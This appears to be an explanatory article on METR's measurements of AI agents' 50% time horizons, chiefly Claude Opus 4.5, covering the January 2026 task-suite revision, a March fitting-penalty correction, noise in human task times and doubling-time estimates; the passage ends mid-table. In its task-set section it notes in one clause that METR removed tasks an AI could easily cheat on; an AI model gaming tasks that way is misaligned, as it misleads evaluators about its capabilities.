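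The earlier readings' close fit to a trend line is a better argument for giving Opus 4.5 more weight. All five 2025 readings before it lie within 18% of the fitted trend, although their intervals extend to about twice the estimate. Most of METR's error therefore seems to be shared between models, so comparisons between them may be much more precise than the published intervals suggest. That favors the bottom row of the likelihood-ratio table. The same line predicted 191 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon was 51% above that, a larger deviation than for any of the other five.

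Even this is not a clear break in the trend. A line through five points is so uncertain that a sixth reading as precise as the others would miss it by at least this much about 13% of the time by chance, and METR's reading for Opus 4.5 was less precise than the others. The line is also smooth partly because it leaves out models that did not set records, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lopsided interval is another reason for a larger update. The suite measured long horizons less precisely than short ones, so a model with a true horizon of ten hours could easily have been estimated at five, while a model with a true horizon of two hours seldom would have been. The December estimate was therefore stronger evidence against low values than against high ones.

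Because the interval is wider above the estimate than below it, one can give the measurement a standard deviation of 0.49 on the lower side and 0.75 on the upper. With the earlier expectation of 200 minutes, the combined estimate for Opus 4.5 then rises from 223 to about 233 minutes, and the chance that its true horizon was longer than METR's 289 minutes rises from 22% to 25%. Both growth predictions lie below 289 minutes, so the likelihood ratio depends on the lower standard deviation. It increases from 1.16 to 1.27, which raises the probability of the fast rate from 54% to 56%. The interval included values far above the estimate, but the measurement did not make them especially likely.

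Later work mostly supported the view that growth had sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight types of growth curve on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's horizon on its revised tasks. Two separate straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held when Epoch prepared the data so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

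The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggested that AI companies had not focused their training on such restricted conditions, but added that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can train intensively, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

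Some people wondered whether growth was becoming faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. METR's data were not enough to tell, even after the January revision. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four growth curves to the revised results, and all four fit about equally well. The steady exponential curve predicted the first AI with a one-month horizon in September 2028, while an accelerating curve predicted it in November 2027.

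Part of the speed-up since 2024 may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. According to Nguyen and Fithian, going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through much of the easier stretch in 2024, which would make growth that year look too fast. The objection does not apply to the 2025 estimates, because they began at about an hour, where difficulty again rises steadily with task length.

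## The January 2026 re-measurement with more long tasks

METR was already building longer tasks and improving its existing ones before it tested Opus 4.5. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it did so because frontier models could already complete many of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons, most of which took people eight hours or less.

On 29 January 2026, six weeks after the Opus 4.5 announcement, METR released the new task set, TH1.1, with fresh estimates for 14 models. Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320 (5 hours 20 minutes), and its 95% confidence interval narrowed to 170–729 minutes (2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours). GPT-5's horizon rose much more, so Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's to 1.5 times as long.

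### What changed in the task set

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original time-horizon study, but they had since passed its quality checks.

METR also updated 53 of the tasks it kept. It changed the definitions of 27, the human times of 13, and both for the other 13. In most cases, METR removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or an AI could easily cheat on it. Only 102 of the 228 tasks carried over unchanged.

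*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of automated AI research, breaks down the new task set by source. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, counts the task families.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
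| Task families | 50 | 79 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with a human baseline | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks rose from 14 to 31, but the number with human baselines fell from six to five. METR relied on estimated lengths for the other 26, up from eight before. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to complete the task during quality testing.

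Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated lengths across the whole suite at 29%, or 66 of the 228 tasks. This matches Tadepalli's count of 96 measured lengths among the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which leaves 66 estimated. Of the 96 measured tasks, half take less than about 25 minutes, three quarters less than 1.3 hours, and only a tenth more than 5.5 hours. METR therefore knows task lengths best in the range where Opus 4.5 usually succeeds, and least well at the lengths that determine the upper end of the model's interval. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) gave the guessed lengths of long tasks as one reason not to take the latest horizons literally.

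### Why the interval narrowed

In METR's January figures for the old tasks, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate, and with the new tasks it was 2.3 times. The lower end also moved closer to the estimate, which was 2.6 times the lower end with the old tasks and 1.9 times with the new ones.

The upper end of the interval fell further because the shortage of long tasks had affected it most. With 31 long tasks from a wider range of families, fewer bootstrap samples consist mainly of tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved.

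A rough calculation supports this explanation. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 should reduce it to √(14/31), or 67%, of its former size. On a logarithmic scale, the width of Opus 4.5's interval fell to 60% of its former size.

METR's list of old and new estimates shows that the improvement was mostly limited to Opus 4.5. The last column is the upper end of each interval divided by the lower end, calculated from that list.

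| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change | Upper end divided by lower end, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% | 11.5, 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% | 4.1, 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% | 3.4, 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% | 3.3, 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% | 3.4, 3.3 |
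| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% | 4.0, 4.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% | 4.1, 4.3 |

GPT-5's interval did not narrow in relative terms, probably because its horizon moved closer to the ceiling of the suite even as METR raised it. The intervals for the two versions of GPT-4 widened slightly. Extra eight-hour tasks provide almost no information about a model that fails most tasks longer than a few minutes.

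The new upper end for Opus 4.5 is consistent with METR's December statement that a horizon above 20 hours would be surprising. It is also within the range the new suite can measure. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1, so even the larger suite could not have reliably measured the old upper end of 20 hours.

The new interval is still wide, and METR calculated it as if all 26 estimated lengths among the longest tasks were exact. If METR's experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, the horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 is too high, and resampling the tasks cannot reveal that error. METR reduced the error from having few long tasks, but mainly by adding tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than measured.

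### The old tasks on new software

METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. It replaced Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. It also ran three of them on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. The table gives the 50% time horizons in minutes.

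| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | 320 |

(For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks, METR's main list has 60 and 121 minutes instead of 57 and 119.)

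Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 7% when METR made fresh attempts with different software, although its interval on the old tasks ran from under two hours to over 20. Across all five models, the two measurements typically differed by about 28%, which suggests that Opus 4.5's small change was partly luck. If both measurements contributed equally to that difference, noise from attempts and software alone would give Opus 4.5 a 95% range of roughly 3 hours 25 minutes to 6 hours 50 minutes. This noise accounts for only about 8% of the variance implied by the published interval. Nearly all the rest came from the choice of tasks.

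METR also looked for systematic differences between the two programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that those two models had performed slightly better in its old set-up. Average scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three tasks. METR examined the outliers and found no pattern.

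The new software and fresh attempts lowered Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks raised it by 19%, to 320 minutes.

### What happened to the jump

On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's. Over the 109 days between the two releases, a doubling time of 196 days implies growth of 1.47 times, and one of 122 days implies 1.86 times. The old ratio was above both, which is why it looked like a jump. On the new tasks the ratio was 1.50, close to the 1.47 implied by the slower doubling time.

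From GPT-5's new horizon of 214 minutes, the slow rate predicts 315 minutes for Opus 4.5 and the fast rate predicts 398. METR measured 320. Repeating the December likelihood calculation with these figures, again starting from even odds, would lower the probability of the fast rate from 54% to about 46%.

That shift is small because the lead is still uncertain. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.71, the 95% range for Opus 4.5's lead runs from about 0.9 to 2.6 times. With a correlation of 0.38, it runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 times. Both growth rates are well within either range. The new figures therefore removed the apparent evidence that growth accelerated between August and November, but they don't show that growth was slow.

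Nor did they reduce the total growth measured over 2025. The steps below are calculated from METR's old and new estimates.

| Period | Growth on old tasks | Doubling time | Growth on new tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (164 days) | 2.5 times | 126 days | 3.6 times | 89 days |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (109 days) | 2.1 times | 102 days | 1.5 times | 188 days |
| Whole period (273 days) | 5.2 times | 115 days | 5.3 times | 113 days |

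From February to November, the time horizon grew a little more than fivefold on both sets of tasks. Growth was fastest at the end of the period on the old tasks, but before August on the new ones. The change of tasks therefore affected conclusions about 2025 as a whole much less than conclusions about Opus 4.5.

It is not clear why GPT-5's estimate rose so much. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new task suite and random noise, but it did not publish a rerun of GPT-5 on the old tasks with the new software, so nobody can separate the causes as they can for Opus 4.5. Repairs to faulty tasks may have contributed, since leaving out faulty tasks had lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon in November, and some of the same faults could have lowered GPT-5's earlier estimate.

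### Why growth since 2023 came out faster

Although Opus 4.5's lead shrank, METR's estimate of growth since 2023 rose.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the re-measurement raised the estimated growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. For models since 2024, the old tasks had already given a rate of about tenfold a year, though some readers took the release as news of that rate. The new tasks put the rate for those models at about 17-fold.

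The trend line became steeper mainly because the older models' horizons fell, which lowered its start, while its end rose slightly. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6.

Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which came out 986 days later, the old estimates imply a doubling time of 172 days and the new ones imply 151. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4's new estimate, which alone would shorten the doubling time to 155 days. The increase in Opus 4.5's estimate from 289 to 320 minutes accounts for the other four days. METR's fitted trend uses all the record-setting models, so the increase in GPT-5's estimate also raises the recent end of the line.

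The fall for the March 2023 version must come from the tasks or from noise in the attempts. The new software cannot explain it, because METR tested that version on the new tasks with the old software, Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model.

The long-run doubling time barely moved because GPT-4 is in the middle of that trend. Lowering its horizon makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards, and the two effects nearly cancel. METR noticed that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

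Some of that bend around 2023 may come from combining two task sets rather than from a real change in pace. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because that would have required major changes to the scaffold, so it kept their TH1 estimates. If their horizons would also have fallen on the new tasks, growth before 2023 was faster than the combined line suggests.

The post-2023 comparison avoids that problem because it uses only TH1.1 estimates for the newer trend. But it still compares slightly different groups of models, since METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models with TH1 estimates. METR skipped some because they were no longer available and others because they were far from the frontier when they came out.

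### Comparing old and new estimates

METR's new doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR pointed out, this is less reassuring than it seems, because the old interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Much of the suite stayed the same, so the estimate should have moved less.

METR concluded that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. It called this a natural consequence of updating the suite without strict rules for choosing tasks. METR accepted this small change in what it was measuring because it considered the new suite better.

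A time horizon depends on the distribution of tasks, so the 320-minute estimate is not simply a more precise measurement of what METR had measured as 289 minutes. The 11% rise also does not mean that the model improved or that the December estimate was 11% too low.

The two figures agree closely, but they also don't confirm each other independently, because many of the same tasks were used for both. Zhao found that the two public datasets share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs. The shared runs are only about 7% of the TH1.1 data, so most of the attempts are new, but the shared tasks are 68% of the new suite. If the shared tasks suit Opus 4.5 unusually well, both estimates are too high.

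Mixing old and new estimates can create or hide a jump between models. Opus 4.5's new horizon is 2.3 times GPT-5's old one, while its old horizon is 1.35 times GPT-5's new one. No single factor converts old estimates to new ones, because the new estimates range from less than half the old ones (for the November 2023 version of GPT-4) to about one and a half times (for GPT-5).

METR's January release had no TH1.1 estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the previous record holder, so the most direct comparison from December remained unresolved. That model's horizon on the old tasks was 173 minutes in the same list. If it had gained 11%, as Opus 4.5 did, its new horizon would have been 192 minutes, and Opus 4.5's would have been 1.7 times as long. If it had gained 55%, as GPT-5 did, its horizon would have been 268 minutes, and Opus 4.5's only 1.2 times as long. METR added the model to the TH1.1 results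 on 3 February.

METR soon faced the same measurement problem with the larger suite. In January, it warned that TH1.1 contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as "nearly saturated" and called for still longer tasks.

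## Errors the interval left out: analyses from February to November 2026

The additional long tasks narrowed Opus 4.5's interval to 170–729 minutes, but they could not fix errors shared by every bootstrap round. A mistake in the formula or in the human times can shift all the rounds in the same direction without widening the interval. During 2026, METR and several outside analysts tried to estimate the size of these errors.

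### The penalty METR removed in March

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the program that fits the success curves. In a note on 20 March, METR explained that the program should have picked the horizon h and slope β that made the observed passes and failures most likely. It had instead maximized

10 × L − β²

Here L is the weighted log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a curve gives to the observed results. Subtracting β² penalizes steep curves, so every curve was slightly too flat. METR fixed this by raising the 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter.

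A flatter curve can lengthen a strong AI's 50% time horizon and shorten a weak AI's. The penalty does not involve h, so the program still chose the h at which the weighted number of predicted successes matched the AI's actual results. Most of the tasks are far shorter than a strong AI's horizon. A flatter curve predicts fewer successes on those tasks, so matching the total requires more predicted successes on the long ones, and the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. For a weak AI, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the effect reverses and the horizon comes out too short. METR found this pattern in its results, and also found that the penalty had lowered 80% horizons for models in general.

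In the invented suite from the worked bootstrap example, the best-fitting curve has a slope of 0.56, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 22 minutes and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. If a penalty makes the slope 10% shallower and the predicted number of successes stays the same, the 50% horizon rises to about five hours and the 80% horizon falls to 19 minutes.

According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes fell to no less than 256 minutes, or 4 hours 16 minutes. The cut was probably smaller than 20%, because the penalty distorted the strongest models' estimates most and by March Opus 4.5 was no longer the strongest. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, fell by at least 14%, from the "more than 14 hours" that Derek Thompson had reported to 11 hours 59 minutes.

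The ends of Opus 4.5's interval came from the same penalized fits, so they were wrong too. The upper end was probably further off than the lower one, since the rounds near it are the ones where the model looked strongest. Cutting both ends by 20% would give 136 to 583 minutes, or roughly 2 hours 15 minutes to 9 hours 45 minutes.

### Failures on very easy tasks

The March mistake led METR to check whether other choices in its method mattered as much. Most of the figures in METR's note are for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Because that horizon was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure, the data constrained the model's curve least, and the choice of formula affected it most. The figures are therefore better read as outer limits on how far the Opus 4.5 estimate could shift than as corrections to it.

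AIs occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures distort the fitted curve. The fitting program scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave each result. If the curve gave the AI a 99.9% chance of success and the AI failed, the loss is ln 1000, or 6.9. If the chance was 50%, the loss is only ln 2, or 0.7. One failure on a ten-second task therefore counts as much as ten failures near the horizon. The program reduces this loss by fitting a flatter curve, which gives short tasks a lower chance of success. As with the penalty, a flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

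To measure the effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, so failures on short tasks did not add much to the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5.

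METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995 to allow for a careless mistake on any task. Another replaces the logistic curve with the Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model survival times, and treats failing a task as a death. Others use no formula and average the results of tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

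Even a 35% cut from 320 minutes would leave Opus 4.5 at 208 minutes, about three and a half hours. METR found that the alternative estimates generally fell within the published intervals. It still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

### One slope for all models

To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks from an AI's results, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing family. It repeated this for every family and every AI. The best predictions came from a version of METR's own curve in which all the AIs share a single slope and differ only in their horizons.

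METR had first tried pulling each AI's slope part of the way toward the average. The predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so the best version gave every AI the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each AI apparently added more noise than information.

This weakens much of what people inferred from Opus 4.5's slope in December. If individual slopes predict so poorly, a good part of the difference from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope was probably luck with the tasks. The result also gives some support to Shashwat Goel's fixed-slope recalculation, which is close to the version that predicts best.

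Using a shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5's curve was also shallow, so its horizon would probably fall too, but by less.

Another check concerned tasks that AIs might have seen in training. METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks as public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Removing them usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, in either direction. For Opus 4.5, a change of that size would be about half an hour at most. Nathan Witkin's worry about leaked answers therefore seems to matter little for this estimate, though the check covers only the tasks METR lists as public.

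Opus 4.6 was again the exception, with its time horizon dropping 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. On the four RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.5 had not always solved, Opus 4.6's success rates were between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR took the drop mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

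### Noise in the human times

METR was least sure about the task lengths. It compared different people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of single baselines are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging several baselines reduces the error. Experts or researchers estimated some lengths instead, including those of most of the longest tasks, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four.

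These errors do not cancel out at the top of the range. Suppose 30 tasks really take eight hours and 15 really take 16. An estimator gets a third of each group right, doubles a third and halves a third. The estimator then lists 15 tasks at 16 hours, but ten of them really take eight. The longest listed lengths are mostly overestimates because overestimating a task is one way to place it among the longest. An AI that solves such tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

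METR first tried a crude remedy, treating every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. That lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The test gives some information about the worst errors at the long end, but it would not correct a two-hour task listed as six hours.

The second remedy, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds noise on purpose to learn what the existing noise does:

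1. Take the listed task lengths and multiply each by a random error of about the size METR thinks is already there. Short SWAA tasks stay as they are.
2. Fit the success curve to the altered lengths and record the horizon. Do this 200 times and average.
3. Repeat with larger and smaller amounts of added noise, to see how the horizon changes as the noise grows.
4. Follow that relationship backwards past the real data, to the point where the noise would be zero.

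For Opus 4.6, the fitted relationship implies that doubling the noise variance multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57. Removing the noise should then divide the horizon by 1.57, reducing it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This last step is the weak point, because nobody can check what happens when the noise is reduced. In the simulations, adding that much noise lengthened the horizon by anywhere from zero to 150%, so the proper reduction could be anything from zero to 60%.

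The next table gives METR's adjusted figures for Opus 4.6 under four curves. The unadjusted figures for the last three curves are calculated from METR's published percentage changes.

| Curve (Opus 4.6 only) | 50% horizon | After adjusting for noise |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min |
| Every chance of success multiplied by 0.995 | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min |
| Weibull curve | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min |
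| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |

The adjusted horizons are all within about an hour of each other, while the unadjusted ones differ by more than three hours. Noisy lengths and separate slopes are therefore partly the same problem. Noise flattens a model's curve, and a shared slope prevents much of that flattening, so the noise adjustment has little left to remove. Taking off 30% for the slope and another 36% for the noise would correct twice for much the same error.

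The implication for Opus 4.5 is less clear. METR found that noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, and suggested a reduction of about 30% for frontier models. The problem therefore begins at roughly Opus 4.5. Its estimate should probably be reduced somewhat, but there is no good reason to apply the full adjustment for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was more than twice as long.

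### An 80% time horizon between five minutes and 110

The analyses disagreed far more about the 80% time horizon. In February 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results with item-response theory, which testing experts developed for school exams. A raw exam score depends on which questions a student got, so the theory estimates each student's ability together with each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions.

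Unlike METR's curve, the model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A sizable share of the tasks were as hard for AIs as the average task 22 times their length.

With that much variation, it matters whether an 80% horizon refers to a task of typical difficulty or a task picked at random. Suppose an AI's chances of success on three one-hour tasks are 99%, 90% and 30%. One-hour tasks are within its 80% horizon under the first definition, because it has a 90% chance on the middle task, but not under the second, because its average chance is 73%. In this model, the two definitions give the same answer at 50%, which is one reason the dispute hardly affects the five-hour estimate.

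The reanalysis originally argued that METR had measured the typical version and so had overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. A METR researcher replied with figures for the newest model in the analysis, which the researcher thought was Opus 4.5:

| Method | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis, task of typical difficulty | about 110 min |
| METR | 42 min |
| Reanalysis, task picked at random | about 5 min |

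METR's 42-minute figure was already well above the 27 minutes it had announced in December. The researcher argued that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. The reanalysis author agreed that METR had not calculated the typical version but doubted that its figure matched the random-task version either.

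A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition was the right one, but had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent frontier models. The statistician's best guess was that the reanalysis gave a lower result because *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* treats estimated and measured task lengths alike. A ten-hour task listed as a one-hour task would then count as a very hard one-hour task, which would exaggerate the spread in difficulty and make the random-task horizon too short. This explanation is plausible given how noisy METR's estimated lengths are, and it makes five minutes look too low.

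The author concluded that any careful estimate of 80% horizons from the public data would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The 27-minute estimate was therefore less reliable than the five-hour one, though some readers in December had assumed the opposite. METR had given the 80% horizon little thought at first, including it as a check on the 50% horizon.

The reanalysis supports METR's account of growth. Its steady exponential curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's figure for models since 2023. The accelerating curve fits equally well, but it predicts that an AI will reach a horizon of 125 years in December 2029, while the steady curve predicts July 2032. The author warned that the ranges are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

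### Does difficulty rise steadily with length?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. METR wrote in its January note that a more flexible curve would be better. In March it fitted a separate flexible curve to each AI, but these predicted no better than a single slope shared by all the AIs.

Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) instead fitted one flexible shape for all 26 AIs together. In their first model, the logarithm of task length in METR's formula becomes a function f that may bend but never falls:

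ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β f(log t)

Each AI has its own ability a, but all share β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for an AI. This function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. The second model also allows individual tasks and whole task families to be harder or easier than their length suggests.

To test the models, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both models beat the shared-slope version on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual AIs, the improvement was too small to be sure of, and the evidence comes mainly from pooling results across AIs.

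A five-hour horizon is well above the flat stretch, in a range where the straight line fits well. Nguyen and Fithian found that the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the bend barely changes Opus 4.5's 50% estimate. It matters much more for the AIs that people compare with Opus 4.5. Six of them had horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The claim that Opus 4.5's horizon is about 90 times GPT-4's is therefore less certain than the claim that it is about five hours, because GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes lies in the stretch where task length is the weakest guide to difficulty.

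The flat stretch also makes Opus 4.5's 80% horizon harder to locate. If an AI's chance of success hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small error in estimating that chance can move the 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. METR's December estimate of 27 minutes was near the top of the range.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the ability a on a suitable scale instead of the time horizon, the points nearly matched METR's chart (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart may track growing ability well even where its time horizons in minutes are misleading. But they warned that the straight line might not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

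Their data also confirm that repeated attempts add little information. If attempts at the same task were independent, an AI should get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%.

### Counting the people who failed

Almost all the errors described so far make the 50% horizon too long. The main error that makes it too short comes from METR's decision to ignore failed human attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would estimate the task's length as the geometric mean of two and four hours, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least four hours.

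On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a check of METR's trend that took these failures into account, which raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would raise Opus 4.5's estimate from 5 hours 20 minutes to between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes.

That increase is a reasonable estimate of the effect if most failures mean that a task takes longer than METR thought, but too large otherwise. Someone who quit out of boredom might have finished soon afterwards with more motivation, and a failure by someone without the right expertise is little evidence of how long an expert needs.

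Ordinary uncertainty in the human times matters less. Widening Opus 4.5's January interval by the 14% that ErnestScribbler found, on a logarithmic scale, gives about 156 to 818 minutes. The change is small because random errors in many separate tasks largely cancel out.

An error that affects all the tasks in the same direction does not average out. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. For Opus 4.5, the estimate could then fall anywhere from 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours. That range is about as wide as the January interval, and resampling could not reveal the error. Such an error is possible because METR's baseliners may, as a group, be slower or faster than the experts readers have in mind.

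The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For a doubling time of 131 days, a 10% change in either direction gives a range of about 118 to 144 days.

ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope but that cannot be tested with the public data. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the short ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Witkin had argued for an error in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

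### Which way the errors point for Opus 4.5

| Source of error | Effect on a strong model's 50% horizon | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on steep curves, until 3 March | Too long; correction of up to 20% | 256 to 320 min after correction |
| Failures on very easy tasks | Too long | No substantial effect |
| Noise in task lengths | Too long near the ceiling, perhaps by enough to need a 30% cut | Some effect likely, size unknown |
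| Flat difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ignoring failed human attempts | Too short; counting them adds 28 to 47% | Up to about 470 min |

The choices that analysts have defended give Opus 4.5 a rough range of about three hours to seven hours 50 minutes. The range is based on a corrected estimate of 256 to 320 minutes. Cutting the lower figure by 30% for noise gives 179 minutes, and raising the higher one by 47% for failed baselines gives 470. If both adjustments apply, they partly cancel, because a cut of 30% followed by a rise of 28 to 47% leaves the estimate between 10% lower and 3% higher.

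That range lies inside the January interval but cannot replace it, because the range leaves out the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite.

The errors that matter for the growth trend are those that affect new models more than old ones. The penalty made recent growth look too fast in this way, and noise near the ceiling probably still does. If Opus 4.5's horizon was really 30% shorter, at 224 minutes instead of 320, and the older estimates were right, the doubling time between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would rise only from 151 days to 164. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5, it would rise from 113 days to 144.

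## What the models and tests of 2026 showed about the estimate

By May 2026, METR had published time horizons for seven more models on TH1.1, the task set it introduced in January. The scores of comparable models help in judging whether five hours was a plausible level for the frontier in late November 2025, although none of the new estimates measures Opus 4.5 again. They also show how fast the frontier moved afterwards, which many people had tried to infer from the December figure.

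METR added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its list on 3 February, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 4 February, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February. GPT-5.4 followed on 10 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. At that point METR had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

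Two of these models are especially useful for judging the December estimate because they came out soon after Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed it by 17 days, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 followed it by 73 days.

### The ceiling returns

The additional long tasks in TH1.1 cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from over 20 hours to about 12. METR added Opus 4.6 three weeks after releasing those tasks, and its interval is slightly wider than Opus 4.5's original interval from December.

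| Estimate | Task set | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
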